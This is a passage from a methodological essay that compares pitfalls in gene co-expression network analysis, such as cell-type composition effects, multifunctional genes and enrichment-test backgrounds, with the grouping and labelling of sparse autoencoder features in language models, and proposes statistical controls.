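One reply is that differences in cell-type composition are themselves biologically meaningful. Glastonbury and colleagues estimate that genetic differences account for 17% to 30% of the variation in cell-type proportions between people. The share of macrophages also rises with body mass index, and more strongly with the amount of fat around the waist relative to the hips. A module that tracks the share of macrophages therefore carries information about a person's health. The reason for a correlation also may not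 matter if the aim is only to predict what a gene does. Farahbod and Pavlidis argue that machine-learning methods can make successful predictions regardless of what their features mean biologically.

This reply is sound, but it doesn't support the usual claim that a module's genes belong to one pathway or share a regulator. If a module follows the share of macrophages, we can conclude only that its genes are active in macrophages, and a single macrophage runs many pathways at once.

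A second reply is that some co-expression persists within cell types. *Cell type heterogeneity in gene co-expression networks* (Bruns, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews this dispute and cites work by Harris, Crow and others that found largely the same core patterns in different cell types. It also notes that Harris and colleagues kept only genes with high expression in all the cell types, so their result may hold mainly for housekeeping genes. In the brain data, links in the bulk network agreed with those in another bulk brain network 14 times as often as chance predicts, but with those in most single-cell-type networks at most twice as often as chance predicts. So some co-expression within cells does show up in bulk tissue, but it is far from the dominant signal.

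Even when two genes are correlated within cells, their correlation in bulk data may have another cause. *CALM3* and *NRGN* correlate within excitatory neurons, and in bulk cortex their correlation is higher than that of 97% of gene pairs. After correction for cell-type composition, it drops to the 82nd percentile, so most of the bulk correlation probably arose because both genes are very active in excitatory neurons.

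### What correction costs

Correcting for cell-type proportions can work very well if the proportions are known exactly. Bruns and colleagues simulated 50 samples with two cell types and seven genes, three of which responded to the same treatment. Before correction, the cell-type marker genes correlated strongly and the three treatment genes only weakly. After correction, only the correlations among the treatment genes remained.

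The results are less clear in real tissue. Farahbod and Pavlidis subtracted the part of each gene's expression level that the markers predicted, then rebuilt the network from what was left. The two clusters that had merged in the bulk data separated again. In three neuronal modules, the density of links fell to between a half and a fourteenth of what it had been, while the overlap with links found in single nuclei rose by between 24% and 175%. Across the whole network, however, agreement with the single-nucleus data did not improve significantly.

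Cote, Young and Huckins (2022), in *Comparison of confound adjustment methods in the construction of gene co-expression networks*, prepared seven tissue data sets in six ways, including no adjustment, and compared the resulting networks with reference collections of gene relationships. PEER and CONFETI, which infer hidden factors from the expression data itself, produced sparser networks that matched the references less well than networks built from unadjusted data. The likely reason is that a factor affecting hundreds of genes may be a laboratory artefact, a cell type or genuine co-regulation, and all three affect expression in much the same way. Removing principal components had a similar drawback in the tissues they checked, leaving fewer false links but missing more true ones.

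Adjusting for recorded facts, such as age, sex and technical details of the sample, did no appreciable harm and brought no substantial gain. Cote and colleagues did not adjust for cell-type proportions directly, so their results do not show that cell-type composition is harmless. One of their reference collections also draws partly on gene expression, so it may contain some of the same bias. Their results still give a good reason to adjust for a recorded label, if there is one, before using an algorithm to infer what to remove.

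### The same model for text

The model carries over to text if documents take the place of samples, and genres and languages the place of cell types. A feature's profile is then its activation density in each domain, such as code, fiction or German news. Let w(d) be the share of the corpus's tokens that belong to domain d, pᵢ(d) the density of feature i in that domain, and pᵢ its density in the whole corpus. The covariance of features i and j, which is the numerator of phi, splits into two sums over the domains:

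cov(i, j) = Σ w(d) cov(i, j within d) + Σ w(d) [pᵢ(d) − pᵢ] [pⱼ(d) − pⱼ]

The first sum measures co-activation within domains. The second is the composition effect, which is positive if the two features tend to be active more often in the same domains. A researcher who computes phi over a whole corpus gets only the total and cannot tell how large each part is.

Suppose code makes up 10% of a corpus of a million tokens, and two features are each active on 20% of code tokens, independently of each other, and never on anything else. Each feature is then active on 20,000 of the 100,000 code tokens, and both are active on 4,000. Across the whole corpus, each feature has a density of 2%, so we would expect only 400 shared tokens by chance. The actual number is ten times that, and phi is about 0.18. Within code, we would expect 4,000 shared tokens by chance, which matches the actual number, so phi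 is zero.

The features could look connected even if they were active together less often than chance predicts within code. If they shared only 2,000 code tokens, half the number expected by chance within code, they would still co-occur five times as often as expected across the whole corpus.

Counting over longer stretches of text makes the effect stronger. If two much rarer features are each active on 1% of code tokens, again independently and never outside code, their phi measured token by token is 0.009. If we instead record whether each feature is active anywhere in a block of 256 tokens, each is active in about 92% of code blocks, and phi rises to 0.92. Real activations are less evenly spread, so the increase would usually be smaller. But blocks this long can make two features look almost inseparable when all they have in common is that they are active only in code.

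Text has a large advantage over tissue because many corpora record where each document came from, while the mix of cell types in a brain sample has to be estimated. But there is no agreed list of text domains. Code, for example, can be divided into programming languages, and each language into tests, comments and configuration files.

### Do feature groups follow the type of text?

The available studies suggest that they often do. Li and colleagues described their three groups, one of them as "code and mathematics", by the types of document in which each was most active. To identify these types, they ran the model on 10,000 more documents from the Pile, a large mixed corpus that names each document's source, and noted which group had the largest share of its features active in each block. Composition predicts clear differences between types of document. The groups also partly match the features'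 directions, so the model itself seems to separate features for code from features for prose. Neither result shows that the features in a group do a common job.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, followed smaller groups from one document to the next. Their autoencoder lets a feature carry over some of its activation from earlier tokens. For each feature, they found the eight "partners" that were most often active within 16 tokens of it, relative to chance. They then joined exam questions from different documents, so that the second document either continued the subject of the first or changed it. The partners were more active when the subject continued, and the difference lasted for up to 256 tokens. Random features, matched for how often they were active, showed no such difference. So the partners' activity depends on the subject of the text,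 even after the document changes.

Luo and colleagues also tested, on a standard sparse autoencoder, whether a feature's activation helps to reconstruct the model's later activity along its partners' directions. It helped only slightly more than it did for random features, and less than it did for the features whose directions were closest to its own. The test measured reconstruction, not the effect on the model's output, but the result gives little support to the idea that partners depend closely on one another.

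For some purposes, researchers want groups of features that follow the subject of the text. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) treats features as "topic atoms" and merges those that are active on similar words into broader topics. A topic label suits such a group, but it would be wrong to present the topic as the group's function in the model.

### Three ways to test for composition

The simplest test is to measure co-activation separately within each domain, such as code or fiction. In the worked example, the link disappears when the researcher looks only at code. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve, 2026) comes close to this test by building a co-occurrence network from a single biology textbook, so differences between biology and other subjects cannot explain the network's links. But the network followed the book's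 chapters and subchapters, so the composition effect may have returned on a smaller scale. The match with the chapters is less surprising because the researchers had favoured features concentrated in particular chapters or subchapters when choosing which to include.

Kendiukhov's feature groups for Geneformer came from 2,000 cells of a single cancer cell line, so a mixture of cell types cannot have produced them. But each token in that model is a gene, and a feature for cell division is active mainly on cell-division genes, so the mix of genes could produce groups as a mix of genres could in text. He adds that 6 to 12 groups per layer covered at least 96% of the features, so it may be nearly unavoidable for two features to share a group. He also trained new autoencoders on a mixture of this cell line and immune, kidney and lung cells, but used them to study responses to silenced genes, not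 to check whether the same groups returned.

If a feature is active on only ten tokens of German news, its correlations with other features there are unreliable. A missing link within a domain may therefore only mean that the feature is rare there, just as a gene may lack links in one tissue because it is silent there.

Instead of splitting the corpus, a researcher can regress out domain. This means subtracting each feature's average activation in a domain from its activation on every token in that domain before computing the correlations. For simple counts, the equivalent is to calculate the expected number of shared tokens in each domain and add these up. In the example, the expected total is then 4,000 instead of 400, and the apparent excess disappears.

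Published examples of this test on features are hard to find, but a control in *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) is easy to adapt. It compares how often a feature is active in two neighbouring chunks of one document with how often it is active in two chunks of similar length from different documents. For a pair of features, a researcher could compare how often both are active in the same document with how often one is active in one document and the other in a different document of the same domain. If the two rates are equal, the domain is enough to explain why the features occur together.

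Varying the corpus mix changes only the proportions of text, not the model. The table compares the independent pair from the example with a pair that has a real link: its features are active together on 10% of code tokens, instead of the 4% expected by chance.

| Code as a share of the corpus | Independent pair, relative to chance | Independent pair, phi | Linked pair, phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 times | 0.20 | 0.50 |
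| 10% | 10 times | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 2 times | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| 100% | As expected | 0.00 | 0.38 |

Both correlations fall as the share of code rises, so a fall alone proves little. Only one correlation reaches zero, and this distinguishes the pairs.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) come closest to this test in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They added 10 artificial texts to 990 from the Pile, including Croatian text full of emojis and explanations of baseball rules in slang. Features for these unrelated properties then stood out as strongly correlated, although the model and its autoencoder were unchanged. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary Pile texts, features for questions and answers co-occurred with features for software because the Pile contains many pages from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites.

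All three tests can remove a real association. Jiang and colleagues also examined the data used to fine-tune Tulu-3, an open language model, and found that features for mathematics and lists in the prompts co-occurred with features for "hope" in the answers. Many answers to mathematics problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". Tulu-3 had learned this pattern from the mix of training examples, and wrote the phrase even in answer to some coding prompts that had several parts and a named character. Regressing out "mathematics" could have removed the clue that led to the discovery of this behaviour.

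Dividing the corpus into very narrow domains has the same drawback. Within Python files, a feature for Python is active nearly everywhere and correlates with almost nothing, although it may play a large part in the model's computation. Reporting co-activation both across the corpus and within domains is therefore safer. If a group's features are correlated across the corpus but not within domains, a label such as "active on code" is better than any description of what the features do.

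## Do members that fit everywhere make any label look right?

Some genes take part in so many processes that they are a safe guess for almost any of them. The usual example is *TP53*, which helps to prevent cancer. If such a gene also correlates with many other genes, a method that predicts function from co-expression will often link it to whatever function is being studied, and the prediction will often be correct. These correct predictions are not evidence for guilt by association, because they depend on how many functions the gene has, not on which genes it correlates with. This problem is separate from the composition effect and can arise even if every correlation reflects real regulation inside cells.

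### The case for guilt by association

The 2005 survey by Wolfe and colleagues is still one of the best arguments that guilt by association works. They collected human, mouse and rat data from 8,341 microarrays, chips that each measure thousands of genes in one sample. From these they built five co-expression networks, one for each of four types of chip and one that combined all the data for 6,624 genes. For each gene, they took the 250 genes most strongly co-expressed with it and tested whether a GO term was more common among them than expected by chance. They repeated this for 902 GO terms, which gave every gene a score for every term.

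They judged the scores by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen gene with a given GO term has a better score than a randomly chosen gene without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In research on gene function prediction, an AUC above 0.7 counts as good and one above 0.9 is unusual.

The AUCs of the GO terms centred on about 0.7 for the combined network, and on 0.5 when Wolfe and colleagues shuffled the GO terms or the network. The AUCs from the single-species networks correlated at 0.8 to 0.9 with those from the combined network, so the result does not depend on one type of chip.

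The scores were also fairly specific. Scores for "mitochondrion" identified the genes for oxidative phosphorylation, the main way mitochondria release energy, with an AUC of 0.94. But for pairs of distantly related terms, the scores for one term predicted membership of the other no better than chance on average (AUC 0.5). This average would have been higher if the same few genes had scored well for every term. Wolfe and colleagues concluded that guilt by association applies broadly, but warned that many terms had too many false positives for practical use.

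### One ranking for every function

Gillis and Pavlidis (2011), in *The Impact of Multifunctional Genes on "Guilt by Association" Analysis*, asked how well a method could do if it knew nothing about which genes are associated. They gave each gene a multifunctionality score

M = Σᵢ 1 / (nᵢ × mᵢ)

The sum runs over the GO groups that contain the gene. A GO group is the set of genes with a particular GO term, and group i has nᵢ genes in it and mᵢ genes outside it. The score is roughly a count of the gene's GO terms, with more weight for small groups. Gillis and Pavlidis ranked all the genes by M and used the same ranking to predict every function.

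The score has this form because it gives the highest possible average AUC for a single list. If we number the positions from the bottom of the list, and Sᵢ is the sum of the positions of the genes in group i, then

AUCᵢ = [Sᵢ − nᵢ(nᵢ + 1)/2] / (nᵢ × mᵢ)

When we add this up over all groups, each gene contributes its position times its M, and the other terms do not depend on the order of the list. So the total is highest when the genes with the highest M are at the top.

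Suppose there are six genes, A to F, and three functions. A and B share the first function, A and C the second, and A and D the third. The best single ranking for all three functions puts A first, then B, C and D in any order, then E and F. Its average AUC is 0.875, although we cannot tell from it which genes belong together.

On the real GO groups, the single list had a mean AUC of 0.90. This is excellent by the usual standards, but it is circular because Gillis and Pavlidis built the list from the same annotations it was tested on. They make this clear and do not suggest using the list to find new functions. The list shows how much a real method could gain if its data happened to favour genes with many annotations.

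The list also predicted membership of gene sets from outside GO. For 4,069 diseases in OMIM, a catalogue of human genetic disorders, its mean AUC was 0.76. For Alzheimer's disease its AUC was 0.78, while GeneMANIA, an established prediction program, scored 0.74 using protein interactions. These tests are less circular but still not independent of GO, because researchers study a gene more once they have linked it to a disease, and it then gains more GO terms.

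### What node degree predicts on its own

Gillis and Pavlidis avoided the circularity by ranking genes by node degree, which is calculated from the network without using GO. In a human co-expression network, a gene's node degree had a correlation of only 0.28 with its number of GO terms. Even so, ranking genes by node degree alone performed nearly as well as the real prediction methods, and sometimes better.

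| Network used to predict GO groups | Method | Method's score | Node degree alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein interactions | GeneMANIA | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Protein interactions | Support vector machine | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Co-expression | GeneMANIA | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Co-expression | Support vector machine | 0.53 | 0.55 |

The scores for GeneMANIA are AUCs. Those for the support vector machine, a standard classification algorithm, are rates of correct classification, which mean nearly the same thing here. Guessing gives 0.5. With protein interactions, GeneMANIA scored 0.20 above guessing and node degree alone scored 0.13 above it, about two-thirds as much. With co-expression, node degree's gain was a little under half of GeneMANIA's. Node degree also tended to do well on the same GO groups as GeneMANIA, with a correlation of 0.95 for protein interactions and 0.83 for co-expression.

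In another test, Gillis and Pavlidis built artificial networks in which a link between two genes depended only on the product of their node degrees. These networks contain no information about which genes belong together. In a combined yeast network, the annotations of linked genes had an average similarity of 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.23 for random pairs. In the artificial version, the average for linked genes was 0.37, so node degree accounted for about three-quarters of the extra similarity between linked genes relative to random pairs.

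Ordinary shuffling can't show whether a high AUC comes from the associations between genes or from differences in node degree, because it removes both. When Wolfe and colleagues permuted the links between all pairs of genes, an AUC of 0.5 would be expected in either case. Gillis and Pavlidis instead generated 1,000 random networks in which every gene kept its own node degree. One GO group with a real AUC of 0.67 scored clearly higher than it did in the random networks (p < 0.001). Another group had a higher AUC, 0.78, but its scores in the random networks were much closer to the real one (p ≈ 0.035). The group with the lower AUC is therefore better evidence for guilt by association.

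This doesn't overturn the 2005 survey, because Wolfe and colleagues gave every gene the same number of neighbours, 250, which limits the influence of node degree. Similarly, when Gillis and Pavlidis used all the correlations between genes instead of only the strongest, node degree alone had a mean AUC of just 0.52, while a method that compared each gene with its neighbours had 0.71.

The method still had a subtler bias. It did best on GO groups whose genes had either unusually many or unusually few functions. Wolfe and colleagues had checked whether a term's AUC was related to the average number of annotations its genes have, and found only weak correlations, between −0.2 and 0.2. But if a method does well at both extremes, the correlation can be near zero even when the relationship is strong.

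Gillis and Pavlidis conclude that we can never be certain that a prediction is free of multifunctionality. Their evidence supports this as a warning about individual predictions. It does not show that co-expression contains no specific information, since some GO groups clearly outperform networks with the same node degrees.

### When one link supplies much of the score

Gillis and Pavlidis (2012) measured how much of the remaining specific information comes from a few links. They judged performance by average precision, which rewards a method for putting correct genes near the top of its list. At each correct gene, we calculate the share of genes up to that point that are correct, then average these shares. If a group has 20 genes and a method ranks one of them first and the others very low, the average precision is about 0.05. Averaging this score over all GO terms gives the mean average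 precision (MAP).

A well-studied mouse network with 4.5 million links had a MAP of 0.047. Gillis and Pavlidis matched that score with an artificial network of only 23 links among 45 genes, which they built by linking pairs of genes that share many GO terms. This is again circular by design, because they used GO to choose the links. It shows that a network with almost no information can reach the same score, but not that the real network reaches it in the same way. Their evidence that it does came from the highest-scoring real mouse network, which contained 26 of the 100 most useful links of this kind. Removing those 26 lowered that network's MAP by 15%.

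The researchers tested this more directly in the yeast data by deleting each of 72,481 links in turn and rescoring 1,746 GO terms each time. On average, a term's most important link supplied 39% of its performance. That average counts a fall below chance as a loss of more than 100%. If losses are capped at 100%, the average is 24%, which is still large for one link. For example, one group of genes helps to make polysaccharides, which are long sugar molecules. These genes had 27 links among themselves and more than 1,200 to other genes, but a single link supplied most of the group's performance.

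Cross-validation, the standard way to test such methods, does not detect this. The researcher hides the function of some known genes, checks whether the method can recover it from the others, and repeats this with different genes hidden. If genes A and B share a function and have a strong link, the method can recover the function of either from the other, so it scores well. But a biologist wants to know the function of gene C, which is unknown, and the link between A and B has no bearing on C. A good score predicts success with C only if C's links are as informative as the one between A and B. In the yeast network they usually were not, since the 350 most useful links performed better than all the remaining 72,131.

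Protein complexes are the main exception. In the yeast data, 91 GO terms for complexes had a mean average precision of 0.33, far above the rest. Nearly all the genes in a complex link to one another, so no single link matters much. This is also why early clustering worked so well on the ribosome. But while we can use these links to learn which genes belong to a complex, we learn very little about genes outside it.

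High scores from a few links can also arise by chance. Gillis and Pavlidis generated 100,000 random networks, scored them on invented groups of genes, and kept the 876 with unusually high scores. These networks tended to share a small number of influential links, because a high score is more likely to come from a few lucky links than from thousands of slightly informative ones. If researchers try many similarity measures and thresholds on a set of features and keep the grouping with the best score, that score is likely to come from a few lucky links too.

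### Can a generic prediction still be right?

*Prediction and Validation of Gene-Disease Associations* (Singh-Blom, Natarajan and colleagues, 2013) compared several methods for finding disease genes with a simple list, used for every disease, that ranked genes by how many diseases they were already linked to. The list did worse than all the other methods, so the best ones must have used more specific information.

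Singh-Blom and colleagues' most successful method, Catapult, learns from known pairs of genes and diseases. For the eight diseases with the most known genes, nearly all of its top ten candidates appeared on at least two of the eight lists, and *TP53* appeared on five. The researchers still thought the candidates made biological sense. *TP53* and *KRAS*, for example, do play a part in many cancers, and the researchers remarked on "how completely unsurprising" the results seemed.

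In a 2013 update to their earlier opinion article, Pavlidis and colleagues agreed that a generic prediction may be correct, but were concerned that its correctness does not show how the method works. Catapult's candidate genes for leukaemia included *INSR*, the gene for the insulin receptor. A biologist could easily find papers that connect the two, but both are so widely studied that such papers would exist anyway. Pavlidis and colleagues also objected to treating the simple list as a competing method. In their view it is a null, so beating it is a minimum requirement.

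The 2013 study is closer to the position of Pavlidis and colleagues than they suggest. They read it as an argument that generic predictions are unproblematic, but Singh-Blom and colleagues themselves noticed that Catapult's top candidates seemed to depend more on the method than on the disease. They therefore repeated the test using only genes with a single known disease, where a method gains nothing by favouring genes linked to many diseases. Catapult then did worse than simpler methods, including one that only counts the paths between a gene and a disease in the network.

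Generic predictions are acceptable if a researcher needs a list of candidates that will mostly prove correct, but they are of little use for finding out what a poorly studied gene does. Naming a feature group is more like the second task, because a label that would be equally true of most other groups does not explain why these features are together.

### What plays this part among features

Published versions of these gene experiments are hard to find for feature groups, so most of this comparison is reasoned from the two literatures. The closest counterpart to a gene's multifunctionality is a feature's activation density, which *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) uses to measure how general or specific features are. The densest features are very general. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) repeatedly found one feature, in autoencoders trained in different ways on GPT-2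 Small, that was active on about 30% of tokens and reached a characteristic high value on the first token of a text. Another was active on about 20% of tokens and responded to repetition. Features like these will be active somewhere in almost any document.

Features that are active on many tokens may be real rather than errors. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied features of Gemma 2 2B that are active on more than 10% of tokens. They removed the directions of these dense features from the model's activity and trained a new autoencoder on what was left, which produced very few dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, dense features appeared again. Some dense features track the position of a token in its sentence, while others promote words that begin with a particular letter or affect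 how certain the model is about the next token. Like *TP53*, a dense feature may therefore be real and important, but we can infer little about the rest of its group from its presence.

Some dense features seem to change their meaning from one text to another, so a fixed label would fit them only in some texts. One pair of features separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers steered the model with such features and asked a language model to match the output to examples of the features' activity. For the 11 pairs that responded best, the match was unclear in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts.

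Whether dense features also have many links depends on the similarity measure. As the earlier comparison of measures showed, Jaccard similarity and the overlap coefficient favour common features. Phi does not, but it has a different limitation. Let p be the density of the rarer feature and q that of the more common one. Their phi cannot exceed

√[p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))]

A feature with a density of 1% can reach a phi of at most 0.44 with a feature at 5%, and at most 0.20 with one at 20%, even if the sparser feature is never active without the denser one. Dense features no longer link to everything, but phi therefore still tends to group features of similar density.

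Broad labels can also look right because most features fit them. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues describe one family of features as "punctuation-heavy". About three-quarters of all features in their data were symbolic, so ten drawn at random would have a 92% chance of being mostly symbolic. A label writer could answer "punctuation and digits" every time without looking at the features and would usually be right. Similarly, in the CAFA contest for predicting gene function, predicting the most common functions beat many entries.

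Near-duplicate features could have the same effect as the critical links. Feature splitting produces some of them, and others may come from neighbouring layers that represent the same thing. Deng and colleagues linked features in neighbouring layers if their activations had a correlation above 0.9 over one prompt. This threshold can be easy to reach on a prompt of a few dozen tokens, because any two features that are active only on the same single token have a correlation of exactly 1. If a researcher hides one of two near-duplicates and tests whether it can be identified from the rest of the group, the other near-duplicate will be enough to identify it, however poorly the remaining members fit.

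Deng and colleagues also provide some evidence that a single feature can produce much of a group's effect. They steered the model's answers about countries with whole groups, and then with only the most influential feature for each concept or relation. Whole groups changed the country in 96% of cases, the type of fact in 93%, and both in 90%. The single features did so in 83%, 83% and 75%. The groups' higher success rates support grouping, but single features were enough in most cases.

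Dense features also tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* suggests that the less dense member may be a product of faulty training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues think each pair represents a single line in the model's activity space. Each feature can cover only half of the line because its activation cannot be negative. In a network that ignores the sign of a similarity, such a pair would have one of the strongest links, although its members have opposite meanings.

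### Three controls for feature groups

The simplest control is to rank features by density alone. A researcher takes a labelled group and a few hundred features from outside it, and asks a person or a language model to rate how well the label fits each feature's example passages. The AUC is the probability that a member receives a higher rating than an outsider. The researcher then computes the AUC again, using density in place of the ratings. If the ratings give 0.80 and density gives 0.78, the ratings may reflect little more than how common the members are. A density AUC of 0.22 would be just as worrying, because it would mean the members are unusually rare. An average over all groups can hide both extremes, as the gene results show, so researchers should report the two AUCs for each group.

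The second control measures how specific a label is to its group. The researcher rates every label against every group and reports how many other groups each label fits at least as well as its own. In a set of 100 groups, "punctuation" might fit 60 others, and "closing brackets in Python code" only two. The broad label may still be correct if the members share nothing more specific than punctuation, so the number is better used to inform the reader than to reject the label. It would also help to follow Singh-Blom and colleagues and repeat the evaluation on rare features only, since this could change which grouping method looks best.

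The third control is to delete the strongest links and score the groups again. Testing every link, as in the yeast study, would take too long for a large dictionary, but Gillis and Pavlidis recommend a quicker check. They removed half the links in their yeast network, starting with links to the genes with the highest node degree, and the predictions hardly changed. If removing half of a network's links doesn't affect the score, the score is not evidence about the network as a whole. With features, it makes sense to merge near-duplicates first, then delete each group's strongest remaining link and check whether the group and its label still score well.

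### What feature studies already do

Several recent studies partly account for how common features are. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) come closest to the first control in *Towards Spectroscopy*. They clustered tokens in context by how the parts of a very small language model respond to them, and found a matching sparse autoencoder feature for half of their 510 clusters. They compared each matching feature with a baseline activation frequency to tell whether it was specific to its cluster or active everywhere.

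*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) measures the similarity of two features by their mutual information, which is how much the activity of one reveals about the activity of the other. It divides this value by a term that grows with how variable the two features are. Without the division, features that are active about half the time could score much higher than rare ones. The study then keeps the top 1% of pairs and obtains 814 groups. The division makes common and rare features easier to compare, but mutual information can also be high for two features that are never active together, such as a pair with opposite directions.

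Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, come closer to the second control. They divided their features into 270 groups partly because the groups' descriptions overlapped little, which discourages broad labels. They also tested whether the descriptions could predict how active each group would be on new examples. The descriptions did better than those from random groups, individual neurons and keywords alone. A ranking by density would be a useful extra baseline, because random groups do not generally have the same mix of common and rare features as the real ones.

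A study of a self-driving model shows how a common category can make a result look better than it is. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, kept features that were active in 0.5% to 50% of scenes and linked pairs with a correlation above 0.35. This gave four groups, which identified whether the car was to go straight, left or right with 98.3% accuracy. But the accuracies for the three directions imply that the car was to go straight in 78% to 89% of scenes, so always answering "straight" would have been right that often. The groups also identified 92.9% of left turns and 86.4% of right turns, which is better evidence but not very surprising, because the model receives the intended direction as an input.

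Gagvani and colleagues also repeated the grouping with a method that needs no threshold, and 94.3% of the features received the same label. This suggests that the labels depend little on the choice of threshold. The third control is still needed, because both methods used the same correlations and could depend on the same few strong links.

*Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* does the opposite of filtering. It gives features with a higher average activation more influence over each group's centre. This may suit summarising a collection of documents, where common themes should count for more, but it would be a poor choice for finding what rare features have in common.

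The most common precaution is to remove dense features before grouping. Deng and colleagues, for example, discard every feature with a density above 1% as too generic. But in their preliminary tests, ablating the dense features made the model's output incoherent, so the cutoff removes features needed for coherent output. It also affects some dictionaries far more than others. *Features that Make a Difference* compared three types of autoencoder whose median features were active on 0.24%, 0.43% and 1.10% of tokens. A 1% cutoff would remove more than half of the third type's features.

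Removing the most common features with a cutoff does not show that the bias has gone. The densities of the remaining features can still differ a hundredfold or more, and ranking them by density may still separate members from outsiders. In their 2012 opinion article, Pavlidis and colleagues warn that giving every gene in a network the same node degree removes the visible sign of the problem but may leave the predictions generic.

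Deng and colleagues' own results show that a density cutoff doesn't guarantee specific groups. Before any ablation, the model answered every question in their three tasks correctly. When they ablated the groups for countries and facts about them, it still answered 93% of the translation questions and all the verb questions correctly. But when they ablated the groups for verbs, which had passed the same cutoff, the model's accuracy fell to 73% on countries and 64% on translation.

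## What can go wrong when a group is labelled by counting annotations?

Biologists usually name a module by counting which annotations recur among its genes. Interpretability researchers can name a group of features the same way, using the features' automatic labels. But a raw count is misleading if an annotation is common everywhere. For example, "symbolic" is common throughout the features of Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues. It was the most common class in nine of their ten groups, yet four of those nine had a smaller share of symbolic features than the full set did.

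An enrichment test avoids this mistake by comparing the count with the count expected by chance. *Ten common mistakes that could ruin your enrichment analysis* (Bora, McKenzie and Ziemann, 2026) reports that about 10,000 articles a year mention this kind of analysis in their title or abstract. Because biologists use the test so much, they have studied its errors closely.

### The test and a worked example

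Suppose a dictionary has N features, and K of them have a certain label. A group contains n features, and k of those have the label. If the group were a random draw from the dictionary, the probability of getting at least k features with the label would be

P = Σᵢ C(K, i) × C(N − K, n − i) / C(N, n)

The sum runs from i = k to the smaller of n and K, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Each term is the fraction of all possible groups of n features in which exactly i features have the label. Statisticians call this the hypergeometric test, or Fisher's exact test.

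In an invented dictionary of 20,000 features, 400 have the label "legal", and a group of 50 features contains 6 of them. If the 50 were chosen at random, we would expect 50 × 400 / 20,000 = 1. The probability of 6 or more is about 0.0005, so "legal" looks like a good name for the group.

Now suppose the researcher formed the groups by co-activation in a corpus where only 2,000 features were ever active. The corpus contains many contracts, so 300 of those 2,000 features are legal. The other 18,000 features could not have entered any group, so the expected number of legal features in a group of 50 is 50 × 300 / 2,000 = 7.5, and the probability of 6 or more is about 0.78. The group's 6 legal features are slightly fewer than a typical random draw would contain, so the apparent enrichment came entirely from the choice of corpus.

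### Choosing the wrong background

The background is the set of members that could have entered the group. Timmons, Szkop and Gallagher (2015), in *Multiple sources of bias confound functional enrichment analysis of global -omics data*, describe three reasons why a gene may not belong in it. The instrument may not measure the gene, the measurement may be too unreliable to show a change, or the tissue may not use the gene. The instrument alone can produce highly significant enrichment, before any sample is measured. Compared with the whole genome, the genes on one Affymetrix chip are enriched for the annotation "acetylation" with a p-value below 7 × 10⁻⁵¹.

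One example from Timmons and colleagues is a study of ageing in the livers of obese people, which tested a list of 657 genes and found several enriched processes. They point out that almost any list of genes active in the liver would have given these processes when compared with the whole genome, so the test mainly confirmed that the samples came from livers.

Wijesooriya, Jadaan and colleagues (2022), in *Urgent need for consistent standards in functional enrichment analysis*, measured how much the choice of background changes the results. Using a liver cell experiment that detected 15,635 of 39,297 annotated genes, they ran the test against the detected genes and then against all annotated genes. The two lists of significant gene sets had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.44. In a more recent example with leukaemia cells, Bora and colleagues found 207 significant pathways with the correct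 background and 601 more when they used all annotated genes. Wijesooriya and colleagues also surveyed 186 articles published in 2019, and only 8 of 197 relevant analyses described an appropriate background. Some of the others may have used one without saying so.

Even with the correct background, the test assumes that every member had an equal chance of being chosen. This assumption is wrong for the genes targeted by microRNAs, which are short RNAs that reduce the activity of other genes. Bleazard, Lamb and Griffiths-Jones (2015) report in *Bias in microRNA functional enrichment analysis* that the hypergeometric test consistently gave significant functions even for the targets of randomly chosen microRNAs, because certain kinds of gene are over-represented among predicted microRNA targets as a whole. When they allowed for this in lists from 44 published studies, the vast majority had no significant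 enrichment.

Both problems are arithmetic, so they also affect features, as the legal example shows. The right background is easier to choose for features than for genes, because the researcher knows exactly which features were active in the corpus and which were removed by a density cutoff. Features that a clustering algorithm rejected as noise should stay in the background, because the algorithm could have placed them in a group. Unequal chances of being grouped are harder to deal with. Some similarity measures favour dense features, so the background should have a similar mix of densities to the group.

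### Testing many labels

A p-value of 0.0005 is much weaker evidence when it is the best result from 1,000 labels than when it is for one label that the researcher chose in advance. Bora and colleagues tested sets of 1,000 random genes against the pathways in Reactome, another curated catalogue, and on average 10.4 pathways had a p-value below 0.01. Correcting for the number of tests reduced the average to 0.02.

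The most common correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among all the findings. The researcher ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank r for which

p ≤ r × q / m

where q is the share of false findings the researcher will tolerate. All results up to that rank count as findings. With 1,000 labels and q = 0.05, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.00005 to pass alone. The "legal" result would pass only if at least nine other labels had p-values about as low.

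In the survey by Wijesooriya and colleagues, only 119 of the 221 analyses with a statistical test reported such a correction. Of all 235 analyses, only 18 gave the version of the gene sets, and 35 had none of the major faults the researchers looked for. The sample contained only open-access articles, many from lower-ranked journals, but in a larger sample of 1,630 analyses, quality was almost unrelated to journal rank.

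The number of tests can be far larger with features. Testing 300 groups for 1,000 labels each takes 300,000 tests. Searching a dictionary for individual features related to some property has the same problem. With 32,000 features and a significance threshold of 0.05, we would expect about 1,600 false findings even if no feature were related to the property.

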